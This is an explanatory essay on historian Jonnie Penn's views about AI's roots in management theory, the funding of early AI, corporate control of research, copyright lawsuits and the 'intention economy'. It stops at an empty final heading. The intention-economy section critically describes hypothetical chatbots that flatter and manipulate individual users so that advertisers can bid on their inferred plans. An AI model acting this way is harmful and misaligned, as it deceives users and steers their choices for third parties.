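# Jonnie Penn on AI industry power, governance and democratic oversight

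## Who is Jonnie Penn, and why does he say AI thinks like a corporation?

Jonnie Penn is a historian of technology at the University of Cambridge who studies artificial intelligence (AI) as a product of business and government as well as science. He is an Associate Teaching Professor and co-directs Cambridge's master's course in AI ethics and society. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre, lists him as a Faculty Associate. His doctoral dissertation, *Inventing Intelligence* (2020), compared the early careers of four men often credited with founding AI and machine learning in the United States. He also helped run "Histories of AI", a Cambridge seminar supported by the Mellon Foundation. According to the University of Cambridge's page *Dr Jonnie Penn*, he has been a fellow at the MIT Media Lab and a technology policy fellow at Google. A paper he wrote in 2025 with Yaqub Chaudhary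 is being developed into a book.

His main writings on AI and power, in order of date:

- 2018: "AI thinks like a corporation—and that's worrying", an essay in *The Economist* on where AI came from.
- 2020: *Inventing Intelligence*, on the military and industrial priorities that surrounded AI's founders.
- 2021: "Algorithmic Silence: A Call to Decomputerize", a warning to critics of technology against treating dependence on digital tools as natural.
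- 2023: Penn's *Animo nullius*, on AI theory's debts to capitalism and the companies that now trade on its scientific prestige.
- 2023: *Histories of artificial intelligence*, by Ali, Dick and colleagues, the introduction to a journal issue, which Penn wrote with five other scholars.
- 2024: "The Next Tech Backlash Will Be About Hygiene", in *TIME*, on what heavier use of AI may do to basic hygiene.
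- 2025: the paper with Chaudhary, in *Harvard Data Science Review*, on an "intention economy", a market in signals of what people plan or want to do.

The Berkman Klein Center summarises the 2018 essay as arguing that AI was "born of organisational decision-making and state power" and needs human ethics. Five years later, Penn made the historical case at length in *Animo nullius*, which traces parts of AI's theoretical origins to capitalism rather than to neurophysiology, the study of how nerve cells work. He uses "thinks" figuratively, to claim that some of AI's founders modelled thought on the way people had described organisations and markets.

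Penn's argument covers two families of AI technique. Symbolic AI, whose early leaders included Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, models thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules, much as a student works through a proof. The other family includes the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine of the 1950s, which is a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. Today's neural networks descend from it, including large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce language from very large amounts of text. Penn thinks both families drew on ideas about society, but the evidence is much better for symbolic AI.

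### From the office to the theorem prover

Simon came to computers from the study of administration. His book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) treats an organisation as a set of decisions. Each person in a large organisation works from "decision premises", the goals, facts and rules that the organisation hands down, which reduce an impossible problem to one that a single person can manage. In Penn's reading, Simon held that all of an organisation's activity reduces to explainable decisions so long as its motive is coherent and does not change. Penn identifies that motive as profit, but Simon's theory requires only a fixed goal. Simon wrote about administrative organisations in general and took many of his examples from public agencies.

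In 1955–56 Simon, Newell and J. Clifford Shaw designed the Logic Theory Machine at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military. The program proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. According to Penn, they reused two ideas from Simon's book, decision premises and means–ends analysis, to reduce how much of the world's complexity the program had to deal with.

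Means–ends analysis is easiest to see in an office. Suppose a town official has to get a leaking school roof mended. The present state is a leak, the goal is no leak, and a roofer can remove the difference. But the roofer won't start without a contract, so getting a contract becomes the new goal. The contract requires money, which the budget has, so the official can sign it and the roofer can mend the roof. At every step, the official compares the present state with the goal and chooses an action that reduces the difference. If something blocks that action, clearing the obstacle becomes the next goal. The clerk who checks the budget doesn't have to think about the leak, and nobody involved asks whether the town should keep the school.

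The same method works for logic as for the roof. A program is given two facts, that A implies B and that B implies C, and has to prove that A implies C. It also has a rule that joins two implications with a shared middle term. Working back from the goal, it needs some X such that A implies X and X implies C. The first fact lets it try B for X. It then only has to prove that B implies C, which is the second fact, so the proof is finished.

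If a program can make any of five moves at each step and a proof takes ten steps, a blind search faces 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences. A rule of thumb that keeps only the two most promising moves at each step leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024, though it may discard the one path that works. Computer scientists call such rules heuristics. The Logic Theory Machine used them to cut off unpromising branches in a tree of possible reasoning steps. Textbooks more often use the term "means–ends analysis" for its sequel, the General Problem Solver, since the first program worked mainly backwards from the theorem, as in the A–B–C example. Penn's account slightly conflates the two programs, though both do resemble Simon's administrator.

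Simon and Newell themselves gave Penn some of his best evidence that their work drew on management as well as on watching people solve puzzles. In a 1957 lecture to the Operations Research Society of America, a body for people who apply mathematics to running large organisations, they presented their work as the next advance in that field. They named Charles Babbage, who designed calculating engines and wrote on manufacturing, as its patron saint, and credited the computer in principle to Adam Smith. They also resisted the label "artificial intelligence" for some years, preferring "complex information processing". Penn is not alone in seeing a connection, as Mamo's *Post-Industrial Engineering* (2011) also looks for links between post-war computing research and theories of industrial organisation.

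Other testimony complicates the link to management. In the abstract of *The Logic Theory Machine*, the original technical paper, the RAND researchers likened their heuristics to methods observed in human problem-solving and did not mention administration. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, quotes Shaw as seeing AI as a way of "going beyond the limits of operations research". This confirms that the inventors started from operations research, but also that they wanted to leave it. Mirowski also quotes Simon, who recalled in 1987 that AI and operations research "went their separate ways" after about 1960. Management's influence looks solid for one very influential program of the 1950s but is harder to trace after that.

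### Rosenblatt, Hayek and the brain

Penn makes a bolder claim about the perceptron, that Rosenblatt built it on theory from Friedrich Hayek's economics and explained the mind's complexity with Hayek's notion of decentralised markets. Hayek argued that prices bring together knowledge that no single trader or planner holds in full. In a perceptron, sensory units send signals through a network of connections to output units, and a training procedure changes the connections when the output is wrong. Similarly, what the machine has learned about telling a square from a circle is spread across the network rather than held in any single unit.

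Rosenblatt's account gives this reading only partial support. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) calls a perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". He says he began with the biological problem of memory storage and wanted a mechanism that would explain the psychologist Karl Lashley's evidence that memories are distributed through the brain. His model neuron descends from one that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. He does mention Hayek, alongside the psychologist Donald Hebb, in a sentence about philosophical approach. But he credits Hayek with a point about perception, that recognising a stimulus is a problem of classification. He was almost certainly referring to *The Sensory Order* (1952), in which Hayek presents a theory of the mind rather than of markets.

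Part of Penn's point can be defended using Pasquinelli's argument, in *How to Make a Class*, that Hayek's theory of mind served to support his view of the market. Pasquinelli reconstructs the reasoning backwards from the economics to the psychology. If he is right, Rosenblatt adopted a psychology that already served an economic purpose, but the purpose was Hayek's, and Rosenblatt need not have known or cared about it. It is safe to say that Rosenblatt drew on an economist's theory of perception, but the claim that he modelled the mind on a market needs evidence that the discussion of Hayek in *Principles of Neurodynamics* does not supply.

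Penn also faults Rosenblatt for not stating the limits of his statistical modelling. This seems unfair to Rosenblatt's 1962 book. In it, he writes that the perceptron is "by no means a 'complete' model" of the brain, complains about newspapers that had announced a Frankenstein monster, and gives a chapter to the capabilities and deficiencies of his simplest machines.

Historians who start from the brain give a different account of the period. *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the shared history of AI and computer science, begins with cybernetics, the post-war study of how animals and machines steer themselves towards goals. John von Neumann's 1945 design for the modern computer called its logic elements "neurons", following McCulloch and Pitts. Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* (1949) was the first popular book on computers. Simon first learned about computers from it,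 and he put together a mail-order logic kit advertised as a "genuine brain machine". Researchers in cybernetics were already working on neural networks before anyone coined the name AI, and that work was cited more than symbolic research through the 1950s and into the early 1960s.

Penn complains that some of this talk about brains contains little brain science. Von Neumann concluded near the end of his life that real neurons mix analog and digital processes and so are not equivalent to switches. But Rosenblatt's chapters on nerve impulses and synapses do contain brain science. Penn's dissertation, *Inventing Intelligence*, is more careful than the title of his 2018 essay. It traces Simon's ideas to management science and operations research, Rosenblatt's to Hayekian economics and statistics, John McCarthy's to automatic coding and teaching methods, and Marvin Minsky's to cybernetics. Of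 these four founders, only Simon drew on management, so the corporation in the essay's title fits him very well and the others loosely.

### The Management Age

The 2023 introduction places these founders in a much longer history. Ali and colleagues, Penn among them, argue that AI extends a "Management Age" that runs from the 1500s to the present, and that people mistake it for a liberating product of the "Information Age", which began in the 1950s. They date the Management Age from the English verb "manage", which appeared in the mid-sixteenth century to mean directing by administrative skill. Their examples go well beyond companies. One contributor to the issue connects biometric identification in India with colonial-era statistics, another follows the scanning of cattle for meat and fat, and a group studies a system in the Argentine province of Salta that was supposed to predict teenage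 pregnancy. According to the introduction, officials or firms in each case used technical systems to sort and direct a population, using techniques that were older than the machines.

The six authors call this a genealogy, a term they take from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. A genealogist expects a practice to have many different origins, some of them accidental, and traces their ties to power. An ordinary origin story instead starts AI at a single event, usually the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The genealogist's main question is why people group such different systems under one name.

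The view that AI has no single origin is a useful corrective to the Dartmouth story, but it also means that AI cannot have been "born of organisational decision-making" alone, as Penn's own slogan suggests. The Management Age is also very broad. The first appearance of a verb is weak evidence for a five-century period, and if management includes offices, empires and livestock, almost any technology can be traced back to it. The concept has some support, because contributors writing about quite different countries and decades reportedly stressed managerial techniques more often than the editors had expected. However, the editors had asked for papers on power and control, so this was not a neutral sample.

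### Does the origin still matter?

A technique can outgrow its origins. Probability theory grew up around gambling, but actuaries who use it are not gambling. Engineers train LLMs by adjusting enormous numbers of connection strengths until the models predict text well. Unlike Simon's program, LLMs have no list of axioms and no routine for comparing a goal with the present state. A column in Communications of the ACM calls today's neural networks "a profound break" with earlier approaches, and Ali and colleagues concede that symbolic programs, databases of expert rules and machine learning appear to have very little in common. Even symbolic AI moved away from Simon's approach. Stephanie Dick, one of Penn's co-authors on the introduction, has shown that later theorem provers far outperformed the Logic Theory Machine with techniques that were not presented as models of human thought.

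Penn answers that the borrowing never stopped. Researchers still measure machines by their play at chess, Go and *StarCraft*, and some train networks by setting them against one another. He also points to mathematics that minds and markets share, such as the loss function, which measures how wrong a system's output is and which training tries to minimize. These examples are suggestive, but he doesn't develop them much. Shared mathematics is also weak evidence of shared purpose, since physicists and bankers use the same calculus.

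The second part of Penn's argument is better. He argues that neural metaphors lend scientific authority to systems whose models came from social and economic life, and he shows that researchers became less cautious about using such language. A 1953 textbook apologised for speaking of a computer's "memory". In the early 1950s Minsky put quotation marks around machine "learning", but they had gone by the end of the decade. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, kept the word "intelligence" out of the title of a book he edited with McCarthy in 1956. Later researchers also used biological metaphors. Ali and colleagues describe Harry Law's study of Bell Labs between 1986 and 1996, where researchers teaching machines to read handwritten numerals used the name "optimal brain damage" for a way of managing a network's statistical weights, though the method was only loosely connected to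 biology.

The objection from origins does not defeat this reply, because the reply concerns what people say about AI now and what they gain by saying it. A judge or a voter who hears that a machine "learns" may grant its owner more than they would after hearing a plain description, and Penn later built his idea of *animo nullius* ("no persons' mind") on that suspicion. The reply gives a reason to distrust the word "neural" in a sales pitch or a court filing. But it would work just as well if the mathematics had come from astronomy, and it does not show that an LLM reasons like a firm, or that it serves a firm's interests because of how Simon described an office in 1947. To show that, one would have to look at who trains the model and what they reward it for.

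The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* links Simon to present-day systems more directly. It groups AI models with markets and bureaucracies as forms of "complex information processing", because they all reduce a complicated reality to simplified categories that people can act on, as a census form or a price does. The comparison is based on what these systems do today, so it doesn't depend on a claim about their historical origins. It is also broader than the comparison in Penn's title, since the essay includes democracy among these systems.

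## How have funders and companies shaped what AI researchers study?

Penn's history of AI's funding is easier to check than his history of its ideas, because there are records of grants and computers. In *Animo nullius*, he argues that AI became a discipline so quickly because its early researchers' goals suited large American institutions, which funded them. Critics of today's AI companies worry about a stronger version of this, which they call capture, where a field comes to serve the interests of whoever supplies its money, tools or access.

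### Reluctant patrons

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring researchers together the following summer. The foundation gave him $7,500. Penn found in its archives that Warren Weaver, who ran its natural sciences division, had privately told his colleague Robert Morison he was "very doubtful" the foundation should do anything at all. Morison thought mathematical theories of the brain were still "pre-Newtonian" and urged McCarthy to invite psychologists to keep the group from speculating too wildly. No psychologists took part, but Morison funded the project anyway, calling the grant a "modest gamble".

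Penn thinks the foundation backed work its own officers doubted partly because it belonged to the American foreign-policy establishment, which wanted academics on its side against the Soviet Union. But the letters he quotes are about brains and seminar formats, with no mention of the Cold War. He infers the political motive from the kind of institution the foundation was. He may be right, but that is weaker evidence than the letters.

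The grant mainly covered the academics. Employers paid for the researchers from industry, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. Of "twenty or so core participants", Penn counts seven with ties to IBM, three to Bell Laboratories, two to RAND and twelve to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then a major defence contractor. Those figures add up to 24, so either the total is approximate or he counts some people twice. Claude Shannon, for example, moved from Bell Laboratories to MIT around this time. The list also makes the group look more stable than it was. Some participants left after a day, and in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) McCarthy says they were almost certainly never all there at once. McCarthy had borrowed the format from workshops he'd heard the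 Defense Department ran.

Besides paying salaries, industry helped McCarthy get the foundation's attention. The National Research Council concludes that he would not have had it without Shannon, who was already famous for information theory.

### The computer at MIT

McCarthy had never programmed a computer before 1955, and neither Stanford, where he had been teaching, nor Dartmouth owned a suitable one. He got his chance when MIT agreed to open an IBM-funded computing centre that twenty-five other New England colleges could use. McCarthy recalled that MIT would get a third of the time on an IBM 704, the other colleges a third, and IBM the rest. Dartmouth made him its representative, and through that job he met Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, who invited him to spend the summer of 1955 with his group. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), while he was there, he and Rochester persuaded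 Shannon and Marvin Minsky to join the Dartmouth proposal.

The machine came with a request to "sell the idea" of computing to other academics. McCarthy told them that programming would sooner or later be as basic to a scientific education as calculus. Professors made up 40% of his students at the centre. IBM gained future customers and McCarthy gained a computer, though he plainly believed in what he was promoting. Rochester recalled that his team also had to persuade IBM's own managers of the value of automatic coding, in which the computer helps write its own instructions. During the Korean War, the team presented it as a patriotic act.

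As McCarthy tells it, MIT's AI project got its funding almost by accident in the late 1950s, and no one, including him, steered the research much. He and Minsky were talking in a corridor when Jerome Wiesner, the head of a military-funded laboratory, came past. They told him they wanted an AI project and asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch. Wiesner also offered them six graduate students, because he had promised to support six mathematicians on a large military contract and didn't know what to do with them. Some of the students then wrote theses in pure logic and ignored McCarthy's ideas.

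### Why did AI outlast cybernetics?

Penn uses these episodes to explain why AI flourished while cybernetics, its older rival, faded. A discipline survives by training students, awarding degrees and placing graduates in jobs where they train others. Cybernetics existed largely in gatherings such as the Macy Conferences in the United States and the Ratio Club in Britain, which could do none of this. Penn takes the point from Andrew Pickering, a historian of cybernetics, and adds that AI had laboratories with machines, salaries and students because its aims fitted those of companies and the state.

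This is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect. Penn notes that Weaver and Morison had also funded the research by Norbert Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth that led to Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, so the same two officers at the same foundation backed both fields. Ronald Kline, the historian Penn relies on for much of the Dartmouth story, attributes the decline of cybernetics to its own disunity. With only two fields to compare, one can't say how much of the difference came from money and how much from AI's founders agreeing on a method they could teach. The money was probably necessary, but AI grew most after 1962, when it gained a much larger patron.

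### The Pentagon's favourites

That patron was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the Defense Department's research arm. Penn cites the sociologist James Fleck, who traced the lasting influence of McCarthy, Minsky, Simon and Newell to their monopoly on access to US military funding after 1963. He also cites Yarden Katz's finding that MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) received over 70% of the agency's AI funding between 1970 and 1980. Penn repeats a claim that AI groups had annual budgets in the millions within a decade of Dartmouth. That looks high for any one group, since the National Research Council reports that Project MAC, MIT's big computing project, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, which comes to about $770,000.

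For ten or fifteen years ARPA asked for little in return for its funding. McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their laboratories' work as "essentially unfettered" by immediate applications. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh discusses Penn's dissertation but takes a different view of the founders, calling them "brilliant boondogglers who diverted a few buckets of money" from a flood of Cold War spending to pursue their own obsessions. ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competition or promised results, and the sums were small beside those for air defence computers. Minsky claimed that Defense Department money corrupted research less than Commerce Department money would have.

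Haigh's account fits the corridor story well. But Minsky was not a neutral witness to the effects of his own funding, and a funder that gives researchers freedom still chooses which researchers to fund. At the main international AI conference in 1977, six of the nine invited papers came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, or former students in Simon's academic line. The agency didn't have to choose research questions to have a large effect on the field, because it had chosen the researchers who would set them.

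DARPA later chose research questions as well. In 1969 Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a "direct and apparent" military use. After a hostile British review of AI in 1973, DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI. It spent $3 million a year for five years on getting computers to understand speech, then cancelled a planned follow-up amid a dispute over how to test the results. When it returned to speech in 1984, it held annual evaluations on fixed tasks. These evaluations helped good techniques spread quickly, though the National Research Council warns that they may also have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried. In the same years DARPA ran the Strategic Computing Program, planned at $1 billion over a decade. Including that program, applied work rose from 58% of federal AI funding in 1984 to 69% in 1988.

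This is better evidence that funders set the agenda than anything from the 1950s, and Penn uses little of it. But it is limited, because the field was clearly no longer just a few laboratories funded by military grants. By Haigh's count, membership of the main American computing society's AI group grew from 1,241 to 3,500 between 1973 and mid-1978, when DARPA's terms were tightening, although membership doesn't measure research.

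### IBM's retreat

IBM did more for AI in the 1950s than any other corporation, but it did not support the field consistently afterwards, which is some evidence against the claim that corporate support built AI. McCarthy had thought IBM "a good bet to pursue artificial intelligence research vigorously", but the company's interest cooled, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, a column from NCCU, a university in Taiwan, quotes Pamela McCorduck's history to explain why. Shareholders wanted to know why IBM was wasting money on playing games. Sales executives feared that customers would find thinking machines too threatening to buy, so they started describing the computer as a "quick moron".

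The column exaggerates when it says that IBM then suspended its AI projects. Work on checkers and chess continued, and by the 1970s IBM was one of the few places working on large-vocabulary speech recognition. It also held more AI-related patents than any other company between 1976 and 1997. IBM seems to have given up on AI as a broad programme around 1960 and kept the parts it could use.

IBM's retreat from AI weakens Penn's emphasis on corporate patrons, since the company can't have driven the expansion of the 1960s. Penn allows for this by confining his main argument about companies to the mid-to-late 1950s and saying that historians still need to separate commercial from military influence after 1960. That will be difficult because in the 1950s IBM earned more from its military contracts on SAGE, an air-defence computing system, than from leasing its own machines. But the retreat is also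 a good example of commercial interests shaping research, because IBM stopped funding work that alarmed its customers. Penn remarks that post-war IBM wanted AI's outputs but not its brand, which, if McCorduck is right, IBM's sales staff considered a liability.

### Topics, findings and tools

People who say money shapes AI research may mean that funders choose the topics, bias the findings, or control the tools. The evidence for these claims differs greatly.

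Funders chose topics from at least 1969 onwards. Before that they mostly chose people, with only partial success. Morison pushed McCarthy and Shannon to widen the range of participants at Dartmouth. They widened their proposal, but the psychologists he had asked for never came.

There is much less evidence that funders and companies biased findings. Penn gives no case of a patron changing or suppressing a result. The closest he comes is quoting Ray Solomonoff, who was at Dartmouth, as saying that the Logic Theory Machine, RAND's theorem-proving program, had solved "the demo to sponsor problem". Solomonoff meant that researchers needed something to show the people who paid. That pressure favours impressive demonstrations and large promises, and AI's founders made many such promises. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation in "much less than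 25 years". But a rash forecast is not a false result, and the Logic Theory Machine's proofs were sound regardless of who paid for the computer.

The early history of AI strongly supports the claim about tools. McCarthy would have had nothing to program without IBM's machine. Later, when he wanted several people to use one computer at once, he needed a hardware feature that IBM had developed for Boeing. MIT paid nothing for its IBM 704, so it had to beg for the part, and IBM was slow to agree. IBM could therefore slow McCarthy's research without anyone there having an opinion about it.

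### AI as a name for the cloud

Penn's account of the 2010s also centres on dependence on tools, and draws mainly on two other scholars. Seda Gürses argues that after the financial crisis of 2007–8, the finance industry promoted large American technology companies as a safe place for big investors' money. To provide the returns those investors expected, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sought revenue from the technology budgets of hospitals, universities and governments, signing them up to rent computing over the internet instead of running their own. Gürses calls this "organizational capture". In Katz's view, "AI" became a loose label for several techniques that all applied expensive computing power to huge, centralised stores of data, so promoting AI meant promoting the cloud.

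A hospital that rents its computing has to redesign its systems to leave its provider, which can raise prices or change terms in the meantime. This is plausible, but the rest of the argument has less support. Penn relies on an interview with Gürses and a 2017 paper by Katz, and he gives no figures for how much any public body spent or how hard it found switching. Companies had good reason to exaggerate the link between AI and the cloud, but the link also has a technical basis, which Katz underrates in the point about language. The computing used to train leading models has risen by several orders of magnitude since the early 2010s, and few organisations could buy that much hardware.

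### Who does the research now?

Newer figures, which are not Penn's, show how much companies control the tools of AI research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%) to companies, one to universities alone and five to universities and companies jointly. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation, so the list does not cover every model. The totals also change as Epoch adds entries. The report credits the United States with 50 models in 2025, while the web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59.

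Universities wrote 68.1% of AI papers in 2024 and companies wrote 11.5%. These shares come from Stanford HAI, which used software to identify AI papers in a database of English-language publications and left out authors with no known employer. Among each year's 100 most-cited papers, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. But Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities.

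These figures record only where authors work, so they don't show that academics set their own agenda. By that measure, McCarthy in 1955 was a Dartmouth professor, even though IBM paid for the machine he used. Companies may also be publishing less because they have more to keep secret. They and other developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. An academic who wants to know why such a model behaves as it does has to study it from outside, with whatever access the owner allows.

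Shares of computing power and of researchers are harder to determine. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, but these figures show who supplies the chips, not who uses them for research. The report's data on AI authors and inventors covers their countries, education and gender, but not whether they work for companies.

A dispute in mathematics shows that companies can now influence a field without funding it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous unsolved problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and colleagues accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Their complaint, which again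 is not Penn's, is about the choice of goals, not the correctness of the proofs. Mathematicians made these problems famous and have their own standing to protect, so readers need not side with them on everything. But whereas IBM in 1955 needed McCarthy to make the case for computing to other academics, a company with a strong enough model can now choose a problem and publish the solution itself, leaving mathematicians to decide how to respond.

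## How does he think AI companies turn knowledge and intentions into power?

In *Animo nullius*, Penn draws an analogy with colonial history to ask how a company comes to own what it builds from other people's writing. In a 2024 paper with Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he forecasts a market in decisions people haven't yet made. The forecast is easier to test than the analogy.

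### Nobody's land, nobody's mind

*Terra nullius* is Latin for land that belongs to no one. After the fifteenth century, European empires used the idea, if not always the name, to claim land where people already lived. Australia's High Court did not reject it until the Mabo case in 1992, two centuries after British settlement began. Penn opens his paper with a remark by Dehatkadons, an Onondaga chief, that nobody can discover an inhabited land. Otherwise, Dehatkadons reasoned, an Onondaga could cross the Atlantic and discover England.

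Penn thinks talk of machine minds now does for knowledge what talk of empty land did for territory. He doesn't number the steps of the argument, but they run roughly like this:

1. People put writing, pictures and code where others can find them.
2. A company copies this material and trains a model on it.
3. The company describes the training as "learning", which is what minds do, and nobody sends a person a bill for having learned from a book.
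4. The company presents what the model produces as something new, a scientific discovery, and keeps control of the model.

The third step leaves out the people who did the writing, much as the colonists' story left out the inhabitants. This parallel explains the term *animo nullius*, "no persons' mind".

The second step also depends on an older habit of treating knowledge as something that can be extracted. In the 1980s, builders of "expert systems" interviewed specialists and turned their answers into if–then rules. When the anthropologist Diana Forsythe asked some of these engineers how they gathered knowledge, they looked surprised and told her, "We just do it." Penn sees the same assumption in the way machine-learning researchers speak of knowledge "domains", as if knowledge already existed in territories where a general method could collect it.

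His main example from the courts is *Silverman v. OpenAI*. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey sued OpenAI for training on their books without permission. They argued that a model's output relies entirely on its training material. OpenAI replied in August that ChatGPT's abilities reflect "a legitimate scientific advancement" in a field devoted to simulating human reasoning and inference. Penn sees this reply as OpenAI using AI's scientific pedigree to defend seizing the plaintiffs' work.

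The reply does appeal to science, but OpenAI presented the point as one the authors acknowledged. It made the point in a motion that attacked only the secondary claims and left the main one, over copying the books, for later. In February 2024 the judge dismissed most of those secondary claims. One of them was that every ChatGPT answer infringes the authors' copyright. The judge rejected it because the authors hadn't shown that the answers resembled their books, an ordinary copyright ground that doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT reasons.

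### A coat and a song

To explain what companies gain, Penn borrows the idea of assetization from Kean Birch, who studies the economics of science and technology. A song is an asset in Birch's sense because its owner keeps control after the sale, unlike someone who sells a coat and can't tell the buyer how to wear it. The song's owner can license it, decide where the buyer may play it and whether anyone may copy it, and go on charging.

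A chatbot is much more like the song. Customers pay every month, the company can change the model or the price, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output to build a competing model. Birch argues that an asset keeps its value only if someone actively manages it. Penn adds that the prestige of "intelligence" is part of that management, because it gives the owner a claim that sounds scientific and has a history behind it. This is plausible for investors but less so for ordinary customers, who presumably keep paying because the chatbot is useful.

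Penn ends with what he calls "conjectural" parallels between colonialism and "data colonialism", Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's term for the appropriation of human life through data. One concerns speculation. Empires backed merchants and colonial companies with military force, as Sven Beckert describes in his history of cotton, and Penn thinks states and technology companies now share a similar interest in expansion. An asset exists only because a state enforces the owner's rights. Another, which he takes from Bruce Buchan, concerns consent. Colonists gave Indigenous leaders gifts, favours and symbols of office to begin trade, and over generations the relationship turned into subordination. Penn doesn't say exactly what the gifts are today, but he cites writing on how technology companies fund academics in a footnote. He also compares the self-government of colonial corporations with that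 of AI companies.

Penn acknowledges that colonists claimed property in land, whereas Birch finds that contract law matters more than property law for intangible assets such as machine-learning models. US law supports this finding. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held that a work whose only author is a machine can't be copyrighted. So a company can't rely on owning what its model writes, and depends on its contracts and on keeping the model secret.

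### Books are not land

The analogy is flawed because copying a book doesn't take it away from its author. People who lost their land also lost their food and homes, often to soldiers. An author whose novel goes into a training set can still sell it, but may lose income if readers turn to machine-made substitutes. Enclosure, turning something common into something private, describes the closed model better than it describes the data, most of which stays open to anyone.

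Silverman's case is also an odd example of a threat to the commons, because her memoir was private property under copyright and readers paid for it. If authors like her win, the likely result is more licensing, which rich companies can afford more easily than universities can. Penn's argument does not distinguish authors who want payment from a public that wants knowledge kept open, and the two may well want opposite rulings.

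The word "learn" may not matter legally. Penn complained in 2023 of a lack of case law, when the lawsuits were only starting to arrive. Crawford and Schultz (2024), in *Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law*, counted more than a dozen about AI filed in the United States that year, several times the total for the previous three years. Most depend on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying (especially whether it is "transformative"), the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. None of these factors requires a machine to have a mind. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of books for a searchable index, and Google didn't have to claim that the index was reading them.

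But a judge did use the metaphor in June 2025, when William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use. He compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer, and thought the authors suing Anthropic might as well complain about schools teaching children to write. Penn had described almost exactly this two years earlier.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Silverman, Golden and Kadrey had filed alongside their suit against OpenAI. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with hardly any effort. He still found the use highly transformative and ruled for Meta, mainly because the plaintiffs presented so little evidence of market harm. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

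Meta won without the mind metaphor that featured in Anthropic's win. That counts against the strong version of Penn's claim, that companies need the metaphor to make the taking look lawful. The weaker claim that the metaphor can help still stands, because Alsup evidently found the comparison persuasive, and it helped him dismiss market harm, the issue Chhabria thought would usually matter most.

Companies have also lost some arguments in court. Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a permanent library, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle. In February 2025 another judge, Stephanos Bibas, rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to train its own research tool, and Ross appealed. These are trial-court rulings and don't bind other judges. The companies lost over piracy and competition,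 and neither judge had to decide whether a machine can think.

### From attention to intention

The idea behind the "attention economy" is older than the phrase. It goes back to Herbert Simon, whose theory of offices Penn finds in early AI. In 1971 Simon observed that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention. Naughton (2026) points out in *Big tech profited from our attention* that Simon was thinking about organisations and saw scarce attention as a problem to solve, whereas Silicon Valley later saw it as something to sell. Search engines and social networks hold people's attention and charge advertisers for access to it.

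Chaudhary and Penn think people's intentions will be the next thing for sale. In "Beware the Intention Economy", published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* on 30 December 2024, they define an intention economy as a marketplace for behavioural and psychological data that signals what people intend. They describe it as a competition to be early in a new kind of persuasion, at first among technology companies that already have the data and computers. They also say it turns signals that companies could not reach before into a commodity. To get those signals, a company needs both a chatbot that flatters and manipulates each user individually and a detailed record of what users tell it in ordinary language.

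Advertisers can already buy people's attention for next month, on a billboard, or for right now, through an online ad exchange. Chaudhary and Penn imagine them bidding on possible futures as well. To take their example of a cinema ticket, with invented prices, suppose a woman who mentioned a film a fortnight ago tells a chatbot that she has worked late three nights in a row. The system classes the new remark as tiredness and infers that she would probably go out on Friday if something prompted her. The cinema makes £4 on a ticket. If one person in fifty buys after seeing an ordinary advert, showing it to someone is worth 8p to the cinema. If one in ten buys among people in the same state of mind as her, it is worth 40p. The extra 32p is the value of the inferred intention, and the cinema, a takeaway and a taxi firm can all bid for it before she has thought about Friday. The winner's offer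 then reaches her as a kindly suggestion that, since she's been overworked, the assistant might book that film.

They also claim, borrowing a phrase from the writer James Williams, that such systems will affect what people "want to want". Selling the woman a ticket uses a wish she already has, but persuading her over several months that she is the sort of person who relaxes by spending money would change which wishes she approves of. This claim is the most original in the paper and has the least evidence behind it.

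### What did the companies actually say?

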